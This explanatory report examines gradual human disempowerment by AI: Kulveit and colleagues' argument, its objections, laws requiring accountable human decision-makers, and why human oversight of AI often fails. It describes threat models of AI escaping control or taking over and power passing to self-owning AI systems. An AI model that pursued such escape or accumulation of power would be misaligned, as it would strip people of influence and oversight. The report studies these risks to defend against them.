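# Institutional safeguards against human disempowerment in a slow AI transition

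## How AI could reduce people's influence over their institutions

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes, without a sudden AI takeover. Writers on AI risk had mostly worried about sudden takeovers, in which a system more capable than its makers escapes their control and overpowers them. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) described a slower route to a similar end. In their account, no AI system has to plot anything. Firms, ministries and armies replace people with machines that do the job better or more cheaply, until people are no longer in a position to insist on anything.

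### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that the large systems people live in, chiefly the economy, the state and culture, broadly produce what people want. Shops stock food that people like, and governments build roads that people use. Kulveit and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed, and that it holds because people have two kinds of influence over those systems.

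People exert explicit influence on purpose, by voting, striking, suing or choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because institutions cannot run without their work, taxes and cooperation. A finance minister who doesn't care about anyone's health still has a reason to fund clinics, since sick people earn less and pay less tax. A general planning a coup needs soldiers who will go along with it. This dependence moves outcomes closer to what ordinary people want, even when nobody votes or sues.

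The argument's next step is a forecast that AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, and that competition will force institutions to replace them. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* illustrates this with an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co. Its owner knows the workers' families and does not want to fire anyone. But a rival buys robots, most customers want the cheapest hammer, and the owner has to follow or close. In a Harvard lecture published as Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI employee, speaking personally, argued that managers and owners also have a strong incentive to step back where human involvement only slows a firm down.

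When AI replaces people's work, their implicit influence goes first, more or less by definition, because an institution that runs without their work does not have to keep them willing to do it. Their explicit influence weakens less directly, as people without wages have less to spend and cannot strike. Where an institution already rewards results that are bad for people, AI systems may also pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff, some of whom would have refused.

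Losses of influence in one system also spread to the others. If voters try to use the state to protect jobs, the companies that profit from replacing workers have a strong incentive to spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and each success leaves them with more to spend. AI-made media and AI companions also give whoever runs them a new way to influence what people believe and want, which makes it harder for people to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible in practice, because the people who wanted to undo it would need the influence they had already lost.

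There is little direct evidence for these claims. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, comes closest, but it distinguishes disempowerment in particular conversations from the "more permanent, structural, and pervasive" loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It suggests the two could be linked if teams of humans and AI systems produce work that fits human values less well than purely human work but still wins out because it costs less. The main argument rests on political history and a forecast about AI capabilities, so a reader who doubts the forecast need not accept the argument.

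### What one citizen has, and what she keeps

A bookkeeper at a building firm, for example, earns a wage that pays her rent and gives her some influence as a customer. Her employer has a reason to treat her decently because it would lose something if she quit, and she can refuse to hide an illegal payment. Once software does the bookkeeping, she loses both the wage and the power to refuse. She still has her savings and whatever the state pays her.

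Governments depend on income tax, although each citizen pays only a tiny part of it. Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens because citizens pay taxes and fight in the military. Governments therefore benefit when their citizens are healthy, literate and employed. If a government's revenue came instead from companies that run on AI, much as oil revenue funds some states today, schools and hospitals would cost the treasury money and bring it little in return. Citizens would keep their legal entitlements, but a legislature could amend them.

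AI could weaken the vote even if people keep it and it counts exactly as much as before. Some of the vote's force comes from what a government risks by ignoring an election, such as strikes, unpaid taxes and officials who refuse to carry out orders. A government with automated offices and automated police would risk much less. Voters may also find it harder to use the vote well if their choices concern an economy that only AI systems can follow, and they learn about those choices from AI systems too.

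Retired people complicate the argument that people's political influence depends on their labour. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they receive fairly generous state support, in part because they vote. Voting can therefore bring people money even when they aren't working. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and governments need those workers. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about whether voting would still give people influence if governments needed almost nobody's labour, a situation no democracy has been in.

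### Richer, with less say

In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but have less say. Suppose the world's output grows a hundredfold while the share that goes to people falls from 60% to 2%, with the rest going to automated firms that buy from one another. People would have more than three times the goods they had before, but almost no influence over what the economy makes. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure basic needs. Relative disempowerment can become absolute. Automated firms might outbid households for land and energy, and households with 2% of the spending would struggle to get the rules changed.

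Relative disempowerment worries those who write about it partly because comfortable people may not notice or mind it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), and treats the present level separately from the chance of losing it permanently. It sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A rich, passive society that could still take back its decisions would not yet meet that test. Using the scale requires a judgment about which forms of influence count, and a single number does not show how influence is spread among people.

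### Objections to the premises

The opening claim, that institutions serve people fairly well now, seems too generous. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared public preferences with government action on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. When a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that their argument requires only some degree of alignment that AI could erode, not that present institutions are just or satisfy everyone. That seems right. Gilens and Page acknowledged that ordinary Americans often got what they wanted when affluent Americans wanted it too, and an economy that no longer needs workers would give the affluent fewer reasons to want the same schools and hospitals. But the objection does make the remedies less reliable, because the worse institutions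 work today, the less anyone can count on them to notice and correct the problem.

Another objection is that gradual scenarios leave out politics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that almost all the feedback in these scenarios increases the harm, while society does not respond. In the past, people threatened by new technology organised. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for limits on AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union's labour protections might absorb some of the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party has its own means of controlling deployment.

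He also proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people bring about because they expect transformative AI, possibly well before it arrives. A strong enough reaction could redirect or stop the technology, so the prediction might turn out wrong because people acted on it.

Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, and it makes confident forecasts of disempowerment look premature. It is a weaker objection to the mechanism itself. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the screenwriters could bargain because the studios still needed their scripts. Resistance depends on the influence that automation removes, so it should work best early. Differences between regimes help only if the places that keep people in charge can withstand competition from those that don't. Jedlička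 concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and he does not specify when resistance would succeed.

It is also unclear whether the power would go to AI systems or to the small group of people who own or direct them. In the second case, humanity as a whole would lose nothing, but that group would gain a great deal. The lecturer in Hyperdimensional leaves both possibilities open. The bookkeeper loses her say either way, so the difference matters little to her. It matters more for policy, because limits on what AI systems may own or decide would not do much against an oligarch.

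Finally, one can accept the whole argument and still deny that the result would be bad. The European aristocracy lost power during industrialisation, but many aristocrats stayed comfortable and most other people gained. AI systems may have interests that matter morally, in which case a peaceful and lawful shift of power towards them could be good overall. People could live off their property, as retirees do. The law would protect them, as it already protects each individual from the rest of society, which could easily overpower any one person.

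Under that bargain, it is unclear what people would sell to systems that do nearly everything better. They could live off capital, but their share would shrink every year if AI-managed capital earned higher returns. The law protects individuals today partly because those who enforce it want the same protection, and machines might not share that motive. Nobody has also established that AI systems have morally important interests. The aristocracy analogy might support a transfer of power that people choose and can reverse for a while, but it is a poor defence of one that happens because companies like Hammer Co. had to keep up with their rivals.

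### Responses, and the case for going slowly

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible responses into four groups. The most modest is measuring how much influence people still have. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, suggests tracking how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions an AI system handles. He thinks trends matter more than single cases because each act of delegation may be sensible, but thousands of them could leave no human deciding anything.

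A second group of measures would limit AI influence, and includes rules that reserve certain decisions for people and taxes on AI revenue. A third would strengthen human influence through measures such as quicker and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates, which are AI systems that negotiate, argue or vote on behalf of a person or group. The remaining group, system-wide alignment, is mostly a research agenda for learning how a whole society of interacting firms, states and AI systems could keep serving people. This is a larger task than making each AI system do what its designers intended. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

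Gradualism is the view that the transition to advanced AI should be spread over many years or decades because of problems like this. A prominent recent example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", which is at the short end of the gradualist range.

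Gradualism is different from the forecast that change will be slow anyway. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. If they are right, much of the extra time will come without a treaty. But a slow transition doesn't protect people by itself, since the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is already gradual. Time helps only if people use it to build safeguards while they still have the influence to get them adopted. This report calls that period the window. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that, in a faster transition, agreements to share power and repairs to slow institutions are feasible only if work on them begins beforehand.

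Four kinds of safeguard might help people keep influence over their institutions. Laws can require that an identified person have the authority to make a decision and be accountable for it. People can try to keep bargaining leverage after their labour stops providing it, by having something else to withhold whose loss would hurt the other side. Public wealth funds and similar arrangements can give everyone an income from what AI produces, though redistribution may just shift people's dependence from employers to the state. AI tools can help citizens follow what governments and companies are doing and debate it with each other before decisions are final.

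## Laws that require an accountable human decision-maker

Politicians who promise to keep humans "in the loop" could mean several things. Existing laws impose at least five duties, which differ a lot in how much they let the machine decide. The table applies each duty to a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications.

| Duty | What the bank has to do | What it may still automate |
| --- | --- | --- |
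| A human must make the decision | Have an employee decide each application | Collecting data and making recommendations |
| A human must be able to override it | Give an employee the power and the means to reverse a result or stop the system | Every decision that nobody reverses |
| The affected person may appeal to a human | Have an employee reconsider when an applicant asks | Every decision that nobody contests |
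| A named human or firm is liable | Answer for unlawful refusals | Everything, at its own risk |
| An AI may not hold an office, own assets or be a legal person | Keep its money and contracts in the name of people or companies | Everything, as long as people or companies remain the owners |

A bank could comply with every row except the top one without an employee ever looking at a typical application.

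### When a human has to decide

The European Union's main rule is Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples are online loan refusals and recruiting without any human involvement. A firm may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

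An obvious way around the rule is to have a machine produce a score and let another organization's employee act on it. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered nearly this situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase what she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its methods, but claimed trade secrecy over the factors and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

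Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effects were significant because, as the German court that referred the case had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. So where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies.

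The judges worried that the law could be circumvented. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. The same reasoning should also apply to AI systems that rank job applicants or flag benefit claims for an official to approve.

But the answer depends on how heavily the person making the final decision relies on the output, and the court set no threshold. A bank that refused 60% of low-scoring applicants, rather than nearly all of them, would have a better argument that its staff were deciding. The test in British law, whether there was "meaningful human involvement", also requires judgment in each case. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling,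 meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and Article 83 lets them fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the CJEU, the prohibition applies whether or not the affected person invokes it, and courts can fully review how an authority handles a complaint. These protections are strong in law, but enforcing them can be slow. OQ complained in October 2018, the authority in Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden to settle whether a German exemption allows the scoring anyway.

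California has a comparable rule for medicine. AB 1979, a 2026 law described in PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*, lets hospitals and clinics use AI for advice but not to replace a licensed professional's judgment. In one respect, this comes closer than Article 22 to requiring an accountable decision-maker, because a clinician can lose their licence, whereas Article 22 does not require the human who decides to be qualified or even named.

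### Override and appeal

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many that employers, schools and border authorities use. Under Article 14, in the text published by Mishcon de Reya, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must enable the people overseeing a system to interpret its output, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar means. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

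Each article depends on the other, because a clerk needs both a way to reverse a result, which the developer has to build, and the authority to use it without a manager's permission.

Neither article generally requires a person to decide each case. For example, a recruiting system could reject 5,000 applicants in a week while an overseer with the power to reverse any rejection reversed none. The act is stricter about remote identification from faces or other biometric data. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

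National market surveillance authorities will enforce these duties. *Art. 14 Human Oversight*, a compliance guide from myctrl.tools, gives the penalty as €15 million or 3% of global turnover. The duties are not yet binding because the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone them (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The GDPR also covers appeals. A firm that uses the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions has to provide the same safeguards. In many ordinary cases, Article 22 therefore gives people a right to appeal automated decisions instead of a ban on them. An applicant who ticks a consent box may not notice that she has given up the ban's protection for a right of appeal.

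Offering appeals costs firms little because most people don't appeal. To do so, people need to know that a machine made the decision and roughly why. The GDPR therefore entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which is roughly what OQ sought from SCHUFA. They also need a reviewer who is able and willing to change the result, which no statute can guarantee.

### Who answers for the result

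Liability rules let a firm automate decisions but hold someone responsible for the results. Under the GDPR, this is the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must be able to demonstrate that it complied with the regulation, which matters when outsiders can't see how a system reached its result.

Liability usually falls on organisations rather than the individuals inside them. This helps the injured person, since a company is more likely than its clerk to be able to pay. But a large company can treat fines as a running cost, and it may never identify anyone who had the authority to decide differently. Liability therefore creates accountability without necessarily requiring a human decision-maker.

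Accountability also requires someone to sue. A legal person is anyone or anything that the law allows to own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, including companies. If an AI system could be a legal person, a firm might assign risky decisions to a system that owned nothing, and the people it harmed could not collect compensation from it. An AI system that owned a great deal would be worse for human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some AI systems may even effectively own themselves, and lists restrictions on AI ownership of assets and AI participation in markets among the possible interventions.

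### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. According to 444's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (2025), he told his party that decisions on public tenders would gradually move from the ministries to Diella, and that procurement would become 100% free of corruption. Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those provisions.

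The court rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November. Although the opposition lost, the reasons reported in 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) gave it much of what it wanted. The judges described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality or capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. Public powers come from the constitution and the law. Using technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace them, so the official or body that holds a power remains responsible for everything it does through AI. The court also set conditions for public bodies that use AI. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if there is a risk that someone has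 manipulated its data.

The court declined to decide the merits, so these statements carry less weight. It held that the decrees were not general rules it could review, and that this group of members could not bring a dispute about the division of powers. Two judges dissented. They would have heard the case, and they thought a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister was more than a choice about image.

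The affair also illustrates why responsibility should stay with people. Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* reported that special prosecutors had placed the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency behind Diella, under house arrest, accusing them of steering contracts to favoured companies. Even though a chatbot can't take a bribe, the people who build it, choose its data and carry out its recommendations can. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reported that the actor whose face and voice Diella uses objected to her likeness becoming a minister and sued the Council of Ministers, the agency, a state-owned company and Rama. If Diella had been a legal person, the government could have argued that the actor should sue Diella instead.

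A rule against AI personhood may carry no fine. A court can instead treat the AI's appointment, contract or title as having no legal effect, or attribute it to whoever operates the system. But such a rule is easy to satisfy without changing who is in control. A company can own the assets while an AI system runs the company and human directors sign what the system produces. The system can then act through the company's legal personhood and doesn't need its own. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Leggett's point that companies in many jurisdictions already have many of the legal rights of people, but not everything that makes people comply, such as human morality.

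### One dismissal in California

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which restricts how California employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss staff. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absenteeism when the absences were protected leave. The discussion below applies the text of the act, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), to a hypothetical warehouse worker flagged this way in the autumn of 2027.

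The software counts as an automated decision system because its classification helps a manager make a discretionary decision about her. The manager may not rely on it alone to dismiss her. If he relies on it "primarily", a word the act does not define, the employer must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may look at personnel files, managers' evaluations, her work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer finds the leave in her file, the employer may not use the software's output against her, so she keeps her job and may never hear about it.

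But the reviewer doesn't have to open the file, because the act also allows him to corroborate the decision with the data behind the output. Here that data is the same timecards, which do show that she was absent. A hurried reviewer could honestly confirm the result and miss the mistake he was there to catch. The dismissal might still be illegal, because the act separately forbids employers to use such systems to violate employment law.

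When the manager tells her she is fired, the employer must also give her a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human corroborated the output, and that the employer may not retaliate if she uses her rights. It must also give her a person to contact, who need not be the reviewer. She can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used, but the act sets no deadline for the answer and gives her no right to have the decision reconsidered.

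Her next step is to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who may investigate, order temporary relief and issue a citation. The commissioner or a public prosecutor may also sue the employer. The act helps her considerably here, because once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than a full-time worker earns in a week on California's minimum wage. In court, the commissioner or prosecutor can also seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees.

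Our warehouse worker has no express right to sue under the act herself. An earlier version of the bill included one, but legislators removed it, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. They also replaced workers' access to 12 months of their data with the description, dropped the rules on "deactivation" (typically, cutting off a gig worker's account), and changed the commissioner's duty to enforce the law into a power to do so. She might do better to sue under the law that protects her leave, where it hardly matters whether a machine was involved. If she belongs to a union, its contract may have waived the act entirely, which is allowed if the waiver is explicit and the contract protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

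SB 947 also doesn't address the more basic threat to her job, which is that the company's managers could replace the whole warehouse crew with robots. The act allows this because humans would have made the decision. A companion law, SB 951, requires employers to include details in the notice of a mass layoff due to automation, such as which job functions they are automating and with what type of technology, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The notice informs workers but gives them no say in the decision. The owner of the imaginary Hammer Co., an identified person with full authority over his firm, could observe all five duties and still dismiss everyone.

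### Evasion and competition

These laws may not last, even for the decisions they do cover. Kulveit and colleagues point out that limits on AI often sacrifice something valuable, and that the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. They expect companies to face strong pressure to delegate authority to AI systems, even when this violates the spirit or the letter of the law.

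Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a proper review of a dismissal costs an employer $50 and the only penalty for skipping it is $500. Skipping the review then saves money on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. If AI systems become so fast that waiting for a human costs another $150 in lost time, that threshold rises to 40%. If the systems also become more accurate, each review catches fewer mistakes. The rule then becomes more expensive and looks less useful, which strengthens its opponents' case every year. A fine that grows with turnover can make skipping reviews unprofitable even when the chance of getting caught is much lower, which is a good reason to prefer the European penalties to the Californian one.

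Firms will probably also resist some of these duties more than others. Requiring a human to make every decision costs money each time, while appeals cost money mainly when someone uses them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, firms will push hardest against the duty that leaves the most decisions to humans and tolerate those that leave them few.

California's experience fits this so far. In 2025, the legislature passed a broader bill, SB 7, which covered virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. Business groups complained about the expense of covering contractors, and the state's Chamber of Commerce launched a campaign warning that too much AI regulation could hurt California's competitiveness, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. Governor Newsom vetoed the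 bill because he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" and thought the state should first see how forthcoming privacy rules worked (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). Only the narrower version became law, but it was signed the year after the veto, so supporters of regulation were not completely defeated.

Firms don't need to evade a rule if they can persuade a legislature to rewrite it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a wider simplification of digital rules. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights campaign group, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change, though the draft could change again.

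Competition between countries adds to the problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge and others don't, the most powerful economies may be those whose populations have the least influence. They conclude that limits on AI will probably be mostly stopgaps.

Competition doesn't always defeat a costly rule. Rich countries have kept expensive limits on business, such as bans on child labour, for a very long time, and their firms did not all move away or find a way around the bans. But adults took over the children's work, so employers and governments went on depending on people. A rule that keeps humans in jobs that machines do better would cost more each year, and the public defending it would be losing its other sources of influence, so the child-labour example gives less reason to expect such a rule to last.

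### Three ways to make the rules last longer

Liability can make evasion more expensive. If a firm has to compensate everyone it harms, the amount it pays for a bad automated decision rises with the damage and does not stop at $500. Putting the burden of proof on the firm, as SB 947 does, also makes a breach easier to establish. But liability punishes harmful or unlawful decisions, so a system that makes accurate, lawful decisions with no human involved creates little liability. Gradual disempowerment could consist largely of such decisions.

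Market-access rules keep firms from avoiding these laws by moving abroad. The GDPR already covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it, so a foreign bank lending to people in Germany cannot escape Article 22 by running its software elsewhere. Firms that want European customers therefore lose the advantage of being based in a country without such rules.

A law requiring an accountable human decision-maker works best for decisions about the people it protects. It has much less effect on a foreign steelmaker that has automated its entire management and sells cheaper steel. To reach that firm, a government would have to make imports conditional on how the exporter is run, which is harder to check and risks retaliation. This leverage also depends on how much foreign firms want the country's customers, so it doesn't work on armies, and it will weaken if automated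 firms come to buy mainly from one another.

Kulveit and colleagues think the success of these limits will depend on international coordination. If the main rivals adopted the same limits, none of them would have to choose between keeping people in charge and staying competitive. A joint American and Chinese slowdown like the one the AI Futures Project recommends would also weaken the pressure to automate first. A promise to keep humans in charge is hard to verify, though. Inspectors can count data centres, but they would find it much harder to establish whether a general in another country weighed an AI system's recommendation before signing it.

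Agreements limited to a few visible matters, such as who may hold public office or own a company, seem more practical than a general promise of human control, but they would leave most everyday decisions untouched. Kulveit and colleagues still think stopgaps could be important steps towards something more robust. A rule that holds for ten or fifteen years could keep experienced staff in place while people work on that, assuming the staff are still making the decisions.

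## Whether the responsible human really decides

An official can sign every decision her office issues without making any of them. An inspector can easily check that the legally required official was present and had the authority to say no, but it is much harder to establish that she used her own judgment. Whether she did depends on things statutes rarely regulate, such as how many cases she gets in a day and what she reads on her screen before she starts thinking about a case.

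### Four hundred cases a day

A benefits officer who has to accept or reject 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, or 63 if she takes an hour of breaks. In that time she can read a summary and click a button, but she can't phone the claimant or compare his bank statements with the rent on his form. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can do 80 a day, and the agency needs five officers to get through all 400. The agency probably bought the system partly to avoid paying those salaries.

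In practice she would spend most of her time on the cases that look odd. If she gives ten seconds to each of the 360 cases that look ordinary, that takes an hour and leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the 40 that look odd. This is sensible, but it won't catch a wrong figure in a case that looks ordinary.

Her attention may also fade because the system is usually right. If it errs 2% of the time, she sees 392 good recommendations and 8 bad ones every day, and after a month many people would accept recommendations out of habit. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) summarises a position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people may pay less attention if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) keeps asking them to approve its actions. If they are right, a law that requires more approvals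 could weaken oversight.

### Automation bias and lost skills

More time would help the officer, but she might still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. She might overlook a forged payslip because the system raised no alert, or refuse a claim on the system's advice even though the papers in front of her contradict that advice. Green (2021) writes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that experts are susceptible too, and that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

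In some of his examples, police used facial recognition software that no rule required them to follow. London officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

Other officials defer too little to algorithms. Judges in several American jurisdictions often detain defendants whom an algorithm recommends releasing before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

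Green is mainly concerned with the quality of decisions, so for him both the officers and the judges failed at oversight. For gradual disempowerment, the two failures are different. The officers who trusted a false match had more or less stopped deciding, while a judge who jails someone against the software's advice is using her own power. But her bad overrides are also the best argument for removing her from the process, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep humans in charge.

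These problems get worse as staff lose skill. An officer who no longer works up cases herself forgets how, and a recruit who has only checked the system's work may never learn. Green describes an old puzzle in automation research, which is that institutions adopt a system because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to monitor it. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one, so the staff end up with a harder job than before and less practice for it.

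A person can also produce good work with AI without learning much from it. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT for a research task remembered far less of their work than those who used a search engine or only their memory. The study did not test how well people catch AI mistakes, and a single task cannot show what happens over a career. But the result is a bad sign for employers who expect novices to become competent reviewers by using the tool. Mitchell, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised with CBS News the longer-term worry that if something goes wrong after people have lost the relevant skills, nobody will be able to fix it, and everyone will have to hope that the systems can fix themselves.

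### Green's review of 41 policies

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills, and sorted them by what they required of the human. Twenty restricted decisions that machines make alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defined the word precisely.

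He concluded that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms reliably, and that the vast majority of research contradicts this. Permission to override does little good if people override the wrong cases. Explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably help either, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. In at least one partial exception, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. So human review can sometimes work, but nobody can tell where from the wording of a policy.

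Green also thinks these policies do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use. His best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and when it does, the judge's discretion does little to answer doubts about its accuracy.

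His remedy is to make agencies prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify the choice in writing. Some uses would be banned whatever the evidence. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm was trustworthy and suited to the decision. If it planned to combine the algorithm with human judgment, it would also have to test the two together in experiments, first with laypeople and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. None of the 41 policies required agencies to test people and algorithms together in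 advance.

Green's proposal seems clearly better than assuming that oversight works. Much of his evidence concerns risk scores and facial recognition, and he wrote before chatbots were in wide use, so error rates may well differ for today's systems. That is a reason to repeat the tests, which his proposal would require anyway.

The proposal fits less well with the aim of keeping people influential. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most of the decisions that need little human discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. As AI improves, honest experiments may increasingly show that the human reviewer adds mistakes. An evidence requirement would then become a reason to remove the reviewer. Anyone who wants people to keep certain powers even when this makes decisions less accurate has to defend that openly, and choose the decisions for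 which the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

### Blame without control

After the Detroit arrest, the three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the police officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a commanding officer and the detective, who had not bought the system and could not improve it. Yet, as Green points out, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

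The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect its passengers, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the people who designed the system or decided to use it.

A heavy caseload creates a problem for laws that require an accountable human decision-maker. A benefits officer has the authority to reject any AI recommendation and can be held responsible for each one she accepts, but her managers set her caseload at 400 cases a day. If the law punishes only her, they can keep the caseload and replace the officer after each scandal. Making the agency pay for the mistakes is fairer and probably more effective, since only the agency can hire four more people.

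### From doing the work to checking it

More people are moving into jobs like hers. Armstrong and Shah report on research by an MIT working group into how more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing used generative AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the group conducted dozens of interviews and also drew on surveys and on meetings with a wider group of more than 50 companies. In the uses it examined, people moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, for instance, an AI tool drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors to edit.

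The researchers found no consistent effect on the skills these jobs require. Some tools were meant to let less skilled people do a task, while others required as much human expertise as before, or more. Many of the interviewees were managers, who may not know how carefully their staff read the drafts. Interviews like these can show that jobs are changing, but not how many AI mistakes the new supervisors catch.

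Companies repeatedly wanted AI to help with what Armstrong and Shah call the cafeteria problem. Someone writing a complicated document needs to consult experts around the company, perhaps by finding them in the cafeteria. The AI would instead predict from old documents what those experts would say. The investment firm MFS explored this for its proposals to new clients, with staff editing the AI's draft.

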